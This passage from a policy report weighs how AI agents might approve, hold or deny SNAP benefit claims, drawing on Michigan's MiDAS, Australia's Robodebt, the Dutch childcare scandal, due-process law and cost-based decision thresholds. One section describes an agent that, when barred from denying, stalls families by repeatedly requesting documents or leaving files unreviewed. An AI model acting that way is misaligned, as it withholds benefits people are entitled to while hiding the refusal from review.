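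A 2015 report on the pilot estimated that a national version would save about $114 million a year. That is only about 0.1 percent of current SNAP benefits, but the other 99.8 percent of recipients don't have to do anything for the check. In 2018 Congress ordered USDA to build the national version, the National Accuracy Clearinghouse. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* rule on interstate matching requires every state agency to send the clearinghouse information about recipients.

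By March 2026, 26 of the 53 state agencies still hadn't joined the clearinghouse, according to PolicyRisk's *SNAP Benefits Double-Dippers Beware* (2026). Each would need an estimated 5,760 hours to set up its reporting. The total is about 150,000 hours, or $15 million at $100 an hour, so the clearinghouse would repay the cost within a year even if it saved far less than the pilot suggested. Until those agencies join, an agent that finds no match can conclude only that the applicant has no case in the participating states.

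Matching works best on facts that rarely change or that another agency updates promptly. Death records are fairly safe to use, though the Texas bot still acts only on a perfect match. Wage records are less safe because they run months behind, as the aide's do.

### What the aide would wait for

A verify-first agent would run all these matches within minutes of the aide's application. If they turned up nothing, only her income would remain in doubt, and the agent would hold the payment until her pay stubs arrived or her employer confirmed the shorter hours. Holding the payment this way is close to current law in an ordinary 30-day case, but the law forbids it on the seven-day track.

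Suppose the clearinghouse shows an open SNAP case in Ohio under her Social Security number. She may have moved from Ohio recently, or a thief may be collecting benefits in her name. The match fits either explanation, so the agent has to ask both her and Ohio. If a thief did use her number, holding her application delays her benefits while the thief keeps collecting, and how long she goes without food money depends on how quickly Ohio answers.

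## The case for leaving denials and fraud findings to people

While Ohio checks its records, an agent with more power could decide the aide's case on its own. It could treat the second SNAP file as proof that she was collecting benefits twice and, if she missed the letter asking about it, record her as having committed fraud. People who hold the third view would let an agent approve her application but never deny it or accuse her of fraud.

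People who oppose automating these decisions argue that a government owes reasons to someone it leaves without food money, but not to someone it pays. A fraud finding needs even stronger justification, because it is a judgment about what someone intended. They also worry that a rule that misjudges one honest family will misjudge every family like it.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, adds that a lawyer can question a caseworker under oath but not a program. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Challengers who never got evidence about how the system worked won 1 of the 11 cases that reached an outcome, while those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart concedes that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach an outcome, so it is weak evidence that access helps challengers win.

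The usual examples come from Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. None of them involved a language model.

### Michigan treated silence as fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system issued fraud findings on unemployment claims. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked and called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence."

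MiDAS compared what workers and their employers had reported, and if the two differed, it sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the worker didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by mail, MiDAS made a fraud finding by default. It had no way to judge intent, and certain answers also led to a fraud finding even if the worker indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS then sent notices and waited 30 days for an appeal. If none came, it demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of two to four times the sum, and it could go on to seize tax refunds and wages.

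Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later an examiner opened a case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Because she had not replied, the agency found in May 2015 that she had committed fraud. It billed her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty, and she filed for bankruptcy the following year.

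Many of the mismatches were not real. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while workers claimed benefits by the week, so MiDAS spread each quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the next eight, though she had truthfully reported no earnings for those weeks.

The state first rechecked 22,427 fraud findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that, in the full review, the agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that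 the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. In most of the reversed cases, the worker had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone.

Findings that involved an investigator were therefore wrong about half as often. This favors human decisions, but the cases MiDAS referred to investigators may have differed from those it decided itself, and their error rate of 44 percent is still very high. Staff who made fraud findings followed the same decision rules as the program. In a batch of cases with some staff involvement, wage averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

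The software was responsible for the speed and for some bad data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that problems importing data often left the software without the information it needed. State law set the heavy penalties, and the agency's managers made the rules. A consulting firm had advised them to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended, but it also proposed the averaging and wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded," according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling in the same lawsuit.

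Michigan Public (2015) reported that Michigan recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times its yearly average. The fund that collected the penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). An agency that makes money from fraud findings has little reason to check them for errors.

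### Australia divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake with a whole year's income. The benefits agency took each person's annual earnings from the tax office, divided them by 26, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. It asked people to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the agency used the average to calculate a debt.

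Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other half. Under a simplified benefit rule, he gets A$550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100.

| | What happened | What the average implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while employed | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
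| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |

He received A$7,150 and was entitled to all of it, but averaging his income produces a debt of A$5,850. Averaging also understates what he earned while he was working, but that doesn't help him, because he wasn't claiming then. The method gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes, which people on unemployment benefits rarely have.

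The software did little more than arithmetic. The law supported the worker's case because it based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging probably broke it. Managers and ministers went ahead anyway. Before the scheme, staff examined about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for missing details. The automated scheme sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the evidence.

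From early 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge those rulings in court, where a loss would have bound it in every case, and it kept using the method on everyone else. It did not concede the point until November 2019. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal."

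An automated mistake can spread to thousands of people before anyone notices, and it can also continue after they do. Many people noticed the problems with Australia's automated debt scheme, but it could continue because it no longer needed a caseworker to agree to each debt.

### Dutch officials demanded all the money back

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is harder to blame on automation. Between 2005 and 2019 the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

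The software was a risk model that scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking, and people then made the decisions. The model used foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and it didn't show officials why a family had scored highly.

The law turned small faults into large debts. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and the statute had no hardship clause. If a mother had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid her full share, she could owe all of it, even if she was only a few hundred euros short. A missing signature could have the same result. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could have considered proportionality all along.

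Managers at the Dutch tax authority made matters worse after the press revealed in 2013 that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants collect allowances and leave the country before anyone checked their claims. More than 800 people had received about €4 million over six years. Parliament demanded a crackdown, and the authority set up a team that often presumed, without supporting figures, that 80 percent of the parents using a suspect childcare agency were guilty. In one case the team classed 317 clients of an Eindhoven agency as fraudsters, although a judge had already found no fraud at the agency. Almost all of the clients had dual citizenship. The authority also denied normal repayment plans to parents it considered grossly negligent. An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, reported in 2017 that the authority was acting unlawfully, but nothing changed.

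A rule that only people may deny benefits would not have prevented this, because people were already making the denials. The people who decide also need the legal power to be lenient and enough information to disagree with the score.

### What the law requires

Besides a hearing before a welfare cutoff, *Goldberg v. Kelly* guarantees notice and an impartial decision maker. In 1976 the Supreme Court set out a more flexible test, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, for deciding how much procedure a person is due. Judges weigh three factors:

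- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the current procedure is to get it wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government, including the administrative burden

The Supreme Court ruled that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The justices reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on poverty and that medical reports are fairly reliable evidence. SNAP is closer to the welfare benefits in Goldberg, because a family that qualifies has little else to live on. The Court's test doesn't require a human to make the initial decision, but it does make a tool's error rate legally relevant. If an agent handles the easy approvals, the state will also find it harder to argue that it can't afford to have a person review the rest.

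The Michigan lawsuit shows the limits of this protection. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that cutting off benefits without notice or a hearing would violate clearly established rights, whether or not the agency used a computer. But according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the same court ruled for two MiDAS supervisors in 2023 because the four remaining plaintiffs had not lost ongoing payments. The agency had accused them over past benefits and sent notices before it collected, and no earlier ruling clearly prohibited that.

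Federal unemployment rules are stricter. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) requires agency staff to make every fraud finding, because these findings depend on credibility and intent. The department still lists the letter as active. Its later *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1* allows one narrow exception for overpayments that don't involve fraud. Software may issue the decision if the claimant has had a fair chance to respond and hasn't, and the employer's information establishes the exact overpayment for a given week. The state can't calculate that amount by spreading a quarter's wages across its weeks. If a claimant ignores a request for information, the state may stop her payments until she responds, but it can't treat her silence as proof that it overpaid her earlier.

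SNAP law reserves both approvals and denials for civil servants, so an agent that approved the aide on its own would break the rules, even though supporters of the third view would welcome the approval. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service says that states' past use of private contractors for this work led to systemic failures.

Congress may loosen the requirement. The House passed a farm bill 224 to 200 on April 30, 2026, according to *2026 Proposed Farm Bill* (2026), a tracker from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies. Before the vote, the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) warned that the House proposal would let states hire private contractors to certify SNAP cases. Two Senate proposals include the same change, according to FRAC's *The Farm Bill Does Nothing to Reverse H.R. 1 SNAP Cuts*. A contractor paid a fixed price per case would have a strong reason to automate.

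Some bots already work much as the third view recommends. USDA says bots in Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico process no-change reports and pass everything else to a worker. The Texas death-match bot, by contrast, begins an adverse action on its own.

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. But a country can authorize such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By that logic, having a caseworker sign whatever the agent proposes may not satisfy Article 22.

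The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Authorities may still automate denials, but the act requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and it gives affected people a right to an explanation. These requirements were to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt.

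### People also refuse wrongly

One objection is that caseworkers also make many bad denials. About one in three people who apply for SNAP fail because they don't get through the process, not because they are ineligible, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. In the year ending September 2016, after Michigan had switched off its automatic fraud findings, judges still reversed or modified 41 percent of the unemployment agency's decisions on appeal. Some of those cases may have dated from the MiDAS years, and people tend to appeal decisions they think are wrong, but an agent might still do better.

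Software may also be easier to check. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that agencies could document and audit their AI systems so thoroughly that courts and the public would understand government decisions better than they do now. An auditor could run the aide's file through the agent twice, with and without the old wage record, and see whether the answer changed, which nobody can do with a caseworker. Stewart wants applicants to have the right to run similar tests with altered facts.

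People's slowness is a better argument for leaving denials to them than the weak claim that they are more accurate, because a shortage of caseworkers limits how much damage a bad rule can do. Without automation, Michigan would have had to hire more staff to accuse five times as many workers in a year, and some of the new staff would probably have asked why so many claimants were guilty. This limit disappears if a worker confirms hundreds of the agent's proposed denials a day, so the experiments on how well people review AI output, covered in a later section, are especially important to this argument.

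### The cost of making every refusal wait

Human review also delays refusals. The delay does little harm to an ineligible family, though they may start looking for help elsewhere later. Review matters most for eligible families whom the agent would have denied.

In the earlier example, a state wrongly denied the aide on day 30 and she got her first money around day 100, a delay of 70 days. Suppose a person reviews each proposed denial, which takes a week, and catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. An eligible family facing a wrong denial then waits an extra 7 + 70(1 − *c*) days on average. That is less than 70 days whenever *c* is above 10 percent, so even a mediocre reviewer shortens the average delay. The calculation assumes that every wrongly denied family appeals and wins. Many never appeal, which makes the review more valuable. But if the wait for review grows from one week to ten, the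 review no longer shortens the average delay.

Some denials hardly need a person. If an applicant reports an income ten times the limit, a caseworker has nothing to judge. Someone who supports leaving denials to people could still let the agent deny these claims based on the applicant's own uncontested statement, as long as it first asked whether she had typed an extra zero.

Approvals also carry a risk, because under this view no person has to review them. A thief could file claims under 500 stolen names and be paid without anyone looking at them. The agent would have to run the identity and record checks from the previous section before approving a claim, and escalate any claim that failed.

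The hardest objection is that an agent barred from refusing can do much the same harm by never deciding. It can ask the aide for one more document, or leave her file in a caseworker's queue. Either way, she has no money for food and no denial notice that states what she can fix or appeal. People who want to leave denials to humans therefore have to treat a long hold as a refusal and require a person to take responsibility for it by a fixed date.

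Unemployment insurance has such a date for people already receiving benefits. The deadline in the California settlement, the end of the following week, is also the federal rule for every state, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. But a new SNAP applicant has no existing payment to continue. If the agent escalates the Ohio match on day 3 and no caseworker has opened the file by day 30, a rule against automated denials doesn't settle whether the agent should pay her or keep her waiting.

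## The case for pricing each mistake and computing the decision

People who hold the fourth view would settle the aide's day-30 problem with arithmetic. They would ask how likely it is that the Ohio match makes her ineligible, what the state would lose by paying her wrongly, and how much longer a caseworker would take to open the file. Depending on the answers, the agent might pay one family and hold the next family's payment.

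In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, McKenzie uses the example of credit cards to argue that "the optimal amount of fraud is greater than zero." The same is true of benefits. A state could end benefit fraud by paying nobody, so anyone who wants the program to exist accepts some fraud and can only argue about how much.

### Two thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that the state should not pay a claim, because of fraud or for some other reason. Let *L* be the loss the state never recovers if it pays such a claim, and *H* the harm of a false denial, both in dollars. Paying has an expected cost of *pL*, and denying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. Paying is therefore better when *p* is below *H*/(*H* + *L*).

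Suppose *L* is $900, or three months of a $300 benefit, and *H* is $2,700. The agent should then pay any claim with less than a 75 percent chance of being bad. This rule is reckless because the agent has only two choices so far.

Now let the agent escalate. A caseworker's review costs *c* in staff time, and the wait does harm *d* to an applicant who is eligible. Assume for now that the caseworker always decides correctly. Escalating then costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*d*, which gives two thresholds:

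- Paying beats escalating when *p* is below (*c* + *d*)/(*L* + *d*).
- Denying beats escalating when *p* is above 1 − *c*/(*H* − *d*).

If *c* is $60 and a week's wait does $200 of harm, the agent should pay below about 24 percent, escalate up to about 98 percent, and deny above that.

| Chance the claim is bad | Cost of paying | Cost of escalating | Cost of denying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 | $240 | $2,430 |
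| 50% | $450 | $160 | $1,350 |
| 99% | $891 | $62 | $27 |

The middle zone comes from research on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an uncertain pattern. The basic two-class version treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If declining is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the system should decide only when it is more than 80 percent sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is then the same whether the true figure is 88 or 96 percent. A benefits agent likewise needs to know only whether a claim falls above or below 24 percent.

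Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers decisions in which different mistakes have different costs, and shows how to avoid assigning contradictory costs. An agency would make that kind of error if it counted the aide's food money twice, as a benefit of paying her and as a harm of denying her.

About 27 percent of the applications flagged by the hypothetical fraud detector in the first section were fraudulent. If all the honest applicants in that example were eligible, the average cost of paying a flagged claim would be about $242, compared with $206 for escalating it and $1,975 for denying it. Denying claims because of the flag alone would do almost ten times as much harm as having a person review them.

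Suppose the agent estimates a 30 percent chance that the Ohio match makes the aide ineligible. Paying her costs $270 on average. Escalating costs $60 plus 70 percent of the harm of the delay, so the two options cost the same when the delay does $300 of harm, which takes about ten days at $200 a week. The agent should hold the payment if a caseworker will decide within ten days, and pay her if the decision will take longer.

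### Changing one number at a time

The thresholds depend on invented inputs, so it is worth seeing which ones matter. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Pay below | Deny above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24% | 98% |
| Loss rises to $6,000 | 4% | 98% |
| Harm of a false denial doubles to $5,400 | 24% | 99% |
| Review costs $200 | 36% | 92% |
| Queue grows from one week to ten | 71% | 91% |
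| Caseworkers make mistakes | 45% | 90% |

The $6,000 loss is roughly what the Pennsylvania identity thief took per application. An agent facing a loss that large should pay only claims that look almost certainly sound, much as the verify-first camp would like. With a ten-week queue, however, the agent ends up paying some claims that are probably bad, because delaying the good ones would do more harm.

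Doubling *H* does not change the first threshold. If a reliable caseworker is available, the agent chooses between paying an eligible family now and paying it later, and the family is not wrongly denied in either case. People who disagree strongly about how bad a false denial is could therefore still agree on which claims to pay immediately.

The original example also gives some support to people who want to keep denials away from machines. Above 98 percent, letting the agent deny saves at most the $60 cost of a review. Requiring a caseworker to make every denial would therefore cost a state at most $60 each time, which is a small amount to pay for protection in case the agent's estimates are wrong.

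Caseworkers also make mistakes. Let *e* be the share of eligible applicants they wrongly refuse and *m* the share of bad claims they wrongly approve. Escalating then costs *c* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)(*d* + *eH*), and the agent should pay when *p* is below (*c* + *d* + *eH*)/((1 − *m*)*L* + *d* + *eH*). The last row of the table uses 10 percent for *e* and 20 percent for *m*. When caseworkers make more mistakes, the agent should pay a wider range of claims, and also deny a wider range, without escalating. A legislature might welcome the additional payments but forbid the additional denials.

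The agent could also pay the first month's $300 while a caseworker reviews the claim. If the review finishes before the second payment is due, an eligible family doesn't wait at all, and a bad claim costs the state $300 instead of $900. This option costs *c* + 300*p*, which is less than paying outright when *p* is above 10 percent and less than holding the money when *p* is below 40 percent. At 30 percent, the aide would get her first month's food money while the caseworker called Ohio. The calculation leaves out the trouble a $300 debt would cause her if she had made an honest mistake and turned out to be ineligible.

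### Putting a price on a false denial

The $2,700 in the example comes from assuming that a wrongly denied family loses $300 a month for an average of 13 weeks, and suffers three times as much from losing a dollar as a typical taxpayer would.

The 13-week average assumes that most wrongly denied families appeal and win. The aide would wait about ten extra weeks if she appealed immediately and won. If 80 percent of wrongly denied families did that and the rest went without benefits for 25 weeks before applying again, the average would be 13 weeks. If only 40 percent appealed and won, the average would rise to 19 weeks and *H* to about $3,900. A program whose appeals are hard to use should therefore be slower to deny. Counting late benefits as lost overstates the harm somewhat if the state eventually pays what it owes.

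The weight of three reflects the family's poverty. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar matters three times as much to a family with a third of the taxpayer's income. If its value is instead inversely proportional to the square of income, the weight is nine. *H* then rises to $8,100 and *d* to $600, and the agent should pay claims with up to a 44 percent chance of being bad.

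Hunger and debt could raise the figure further, since a family that skips rent to buy groceries may lose its home. *H* probably also rises in a recession, when relatives have less to lend and jobs are scarcer. An agent that prices mistakes would therefore become more generous just when the state's budget was tightest.

*L* needs the same care. Paying a family slightly above the income limit does less harm than paying a crime ring, because the money still feeds people nearly as poor as those the program is meant for. An agency could therefore reasonably set *L* much lower when it doubts an applicant's income than when it doubts their identity.

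An agency could also ask the public. Jilke and Bell, in *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?*, asked 2,250 Americans to imagine that relaxing paperwork would let 1,000 more eligible people receive benefits. On average, respondents would accept 192 ineligible recipients in exchange. Jilke and Bell conclude that the public values access highly.

If the number is treated as a price, so that 192 wrong payments are exactly as bad as 1,000 wrongful exclusions, one wrong payment is about five times as bad as one exclusion. *H* would then be about a fifth of *L*, instead of three times *L* as in the example, and an agent that could only pay or deny would start denying at 16 percent instead of 75.

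It would be a mistake to build an agent on that figure, because respondents may have named a number that sounded like a tolerable amount of fraud without weighing one person against another. Republicans accepted 3 ineligible recipients per 1,000 for "welfare," 16 for SNAP and 107 for unemployment insurance. *The Marginal Disutility from Corruption in Social Programs*, by Gaduh, Hanna and Olken, surveyed more than 47,000 welfare administrators and beneficiaries in Indonesia. Mentioning corruption lowered a program's perceived success as much as cutting the aid it handed out by over 20 percent, but the amount of corruption made little difference. Answers from people who react to the presence of fraud but not to its amount can't be used to set an exchange rate.

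Legislators would have to choose the ratio and defend it. They could run the same claims with several values of *H* to see which decisions change.

### Governments already price mistakes in bulk

Both the American and British governments accept that some errors cost more to prevent than they are worth. US law on improper payments recognizes a level of error below which more checking would cost more than it saved. Agencies call this the tolerable rate, and the CFO Council's *Optimizing Payment Integrity Activities* (2021) explains how to estimate it. The White House budget office promised to combat fraud, waste and abuse when it reissued its main circular on financial controls in March 2026, but OMB (2026) kept the appendix that defines the tolerable rate and says that an agency's response to risk "should be cost-beneficial." A review guide from CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general,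 also includes the question of whether programs have reached a tolerable rate.

Britain's public auditor, the National Audit Office, has refused to give the benefits department's accounts a clean opinion for 38 years in a row because fraud and error exceed its benchmark of 1 percent. The department estimates that overpayments made up 6 percent of its spending outside the state pension in the latest year. The auditor's *Report on Accounts* (2026) calls a rate below 1 percent unfeasible under the current system. Reaching it would require a redesign or much costlier checks, which would also affect how quickly the department could respond to claimants. The auditor is considering a higher benchmark based on what cost-effective checks can achieve. The department has told Parliament that it can't set a tougher target until the two sides agree on what counts as cost-effective, according to Civil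 Service World's *DWP rejects call for ‘more ambitious’ fraud and error reduction target*.

These calculations mostly compare the cost of checking with the money it saves. The American guide considers the burden on applicants in a separate step. The British auditor reports that claimants received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for, but it treats £3.7 billion of that as regular spending because the claimants had not reported something. Neither figure includes people whom the department wrongly turned away altogether. An agent that took its prices from these calculations would therefore have a careful estimate of *L* but no estimate of *H*.

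### When the probabilities are wrong

The formulas need *p* to be well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 20 percent of the claims to which the agent gives a 20 percent chance of being bad really are bad. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that in a simple version of this problem only one threshold minimizes the expected cost, and that the cost rises as the agent's estimates get further from the true risk. If the agent overstated every *p* by ten percentage points, it would stop paying at a true risk of 14 percent instead of 24.

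Language models' probability estimates can be off by far more than ten points. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose 87 open mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of settling each. Its estimates averaged 62 percent, but it settled only nine, or about 10 percent. It was better at ranking them. Given one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, it had rated the settled one higher about 71 percent of the time. An agent like that could still put the most doubtful claims at the top of a caseworker's pile, but its raw estimates would be too unreliable to compare with a threshold.

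A simple correction often brings a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models on medical questions. One was more than 99 percent confident on over two thirds of the English questions but got only 66 percent of those right. Dividing the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen using questions with known answers, removed most of the calibration error. Good calibration alone doesn't make the estimates useful, because an agent that gave every claim the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones.

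The upper threshold is more dangerous because it relies on estimates near 100 percent. If an agent reported 99 percent when the true figure was 66 percent, each denial would do about $920 of expected harm, compared with $130 for escalating. This is another reason to pay the $60 for human review.

An agency can also use a separate model to estimate when the language model is likely to be wrong, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does for content moderation. Or it can set different thresholds for different kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's single threshold is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class do better. Whatever the method, the agency has to repeat the tests when it changes models. Across the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate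 wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better.

Ordinary code should make the final comparison. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that telling models the costs of a mistake mostly did not change their decisions, and that computing the decisions outside the models, from those costs and the models' stated confidence, gave better results.

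All of these corrections require claims whose correct outcome is known. Benefits agencies learn that a denial was wrong mainly when the family appeals, and they rarely learn that an unchecked payment was wrong. To calibrate *p* for all claimants, an agency would have to investigate some claims at random.

### Fraudsters who learn the threshold

Random checks are also the standard defense against people who game the rule. If the agent pays every claim that scores below 24 percent, a fraudster can keep adjusting false claims until they score 20 percent. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats *p* as fixed.

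Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, work out how much checking would stop this. In their example, a loan applicant can inflate her assets at a cost of 0.2, in units where the loan is worth 1, or earn a credential honestly for 0.6. If the lender catches her, she ends up 2 units worse off than if it had accepted her. With a 5 percent chance of detection, lying costs her 0.3 on average, so she lies. At 40 percent it costs 1.0, so she earns the credential.

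A benefit applicant usually has no equivalent of the credential, so the chance of detection has to make lying worse than not applying. Suppose a false claim pays $900 and takes no effort, and anyone caught loses the $900 and pays a penalty of $8,100. A 10 percent chance of detection is then enough, because 10 percent of the $9,000 at stake is $900. But a thief with a stolen identity never pays the penalty. If he loses only the claim when he is caught, random checks won't deter him unless they cover everyone. Identity checks therefore have to cover every claim, though random checks can discourage a real person from hiding a second job.

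In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) show that when a program helps everyone who scores above a cutoff, the best policy is to always check reports that are certainly false and apply one audit rate to everyone else who could gain by lying. If the agency checked some lies less often than others, liars would switch to those. An agent that sent only high-risk claims for review would create this incentive. The agent could safely skip questions that can't affect the result, such as whether the aide's brother shares her groceries when she would get the same benefit either way.

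More checking isn't always better, because it also leads to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best amount of checking is the least that deters cheating. They also find that an organization that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer heavy penalties and few checks, while someone who counts that harm will prefer light penalties and many checks. Michigan's unemployment agency kept the penalties it charged, so it had a financial incentive to make them heavy.

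Well-chosen audits might pay for themselves. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) models federal transit benefits in Washington, D.C., and shows that, with the right budget, the savings cover the cost of the audits. That result comes from theory and simulation, and no agency has yet shown that real applicants would respond the same way.

Another option is to randomize the decision itself. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that people have less to gain by gaming a rule that accepts them with some probability than one with a sharp cutoff. A lender might use such a rule, but a state could hardly justify giving food benefits to one family and denying them to an identical one by chance. It could more easily defend choosing at random which files get a second review.

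Even that needs care in SNAP, because a state may not demand proof of unquestioned facts from only the households it selects. A caseworker could instead reread a random sample of files without contacting the families, or the state could run the same record match on everyone.

### Five hundred claims from one thief

The formulas also treat each claim as independent of the others. Suppose 500 applications arrive with the same odd style of email address, and the agent gives each a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent. Each falls below the 24 percent threshold, so the agent pays all 500. But if one person wrote them, they are either all legitimate or all fraudulent, and the state has a 10 percent chance of losing $450,000.

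The average loss is the same either way, but a review is worth more because checking one claim now settles 500. The staff cost falls to 12 cents a claim, and caseworkers can put the review at the front of the queue because they have only one file to open. If they finish in a day, the delay does about $29 of harm to each eligible applicant, and the threshold for paying falls from 24 percent to about 3 percent. An agent therefore has to look for groups of similar claims before it prices any of them.

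If a thief gets one fake claim approved and files nine more copies before anyone notices, the first approval cost $9,000 in total, and the agent should have paid only if *p* was below 3 percent.

The agent's own mistakes come in groups too, and a price based on one false denial doesn't include the longer queue for everyone when thousands of people appeal at once.

### Is an entitlement a cost?

Many lawyers would object to deciding claims by pricing mistakes. If the aide meets the conditions, the law entitles her to the money, whether or not paying her is good value. An agent that denies claims at 98 percent knowingly refuses about two eligible families in every hundred at that level of risk, and the money saved on the other 98 doesn't excuse that.

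Sunstein and Gosset's *Optimal Sludge?* (2020) calls the two sides consequentialist and legalist. For a consequentialist, the right amount of paperwork depends on how many eligible and ineligible people it screens out. A legalist follows the eligibility rules whatever the numbers, and so would not knowingly pay ineligible people even to reach more eligible ones. In the paper's pilot survey, an overwhelming majority of respondents would let some ineligible people in to help eligible ones, unless very many ineligible people would get in.

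Defenders of pricing reply that every procedure already implies a relative weight for false denials and wrong payments. An agency that denies claims at some threshold *t* when it could have paid them is acting as if *H*/*L* were no more than *t*/(1 − *t*). If half the families a state denies over a missed interview are eligible, the state is treating a false denial as no worse than a wrong payment, though few officials would say so in public. Stating the weight explicitly at least lets people argue with it. Judges also weigh the risk of error against the government's costs when they apply the *Mathews* test.

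That reply is fair, but it doesn't show that an agency may trade away a legal duty. Most defenders would therefore have a stronger case if they priced mistakes only where the law leaves a choice. The CFO Council's guide gives an example from Social Security. The law lets some people keep their benefits while they appeal, and if they lose, the overpayment doesn't count as improper, because the statute required it. An agent has no decision to compute in that case, and it couldn't override SNAP's seven-day deadline, the notice period or the civil servant's decision either. It could still decide which files a caseworker should open first, whether another record match is worth the wait, and when to refer a doubtful claim to a person.

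The agency should also set *H* and *L* for the program or for a type of case, not for each family. An agent that estimated how badly this aide needed the money would have to ask about her savings, her relatives and her meals. It might then hold her payment because her mother lives nearby, although the law entitles her to as much as a neighbor with no family.

Even a perfect estimate would not give the state a reason it could put in a denial notice. If the state told the aide that she was still collecting benefits in Ohio, she could show that she had closed that case, but she would have nothing to correct or dispute if it told her only that 98 percent of people with files like hers are ineligible. The agent can use its estimate to decide who looks at her file and how soon, but the state has to base a denial on a fact about her.

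## Whether more checking stops fraud or turns away eligible people

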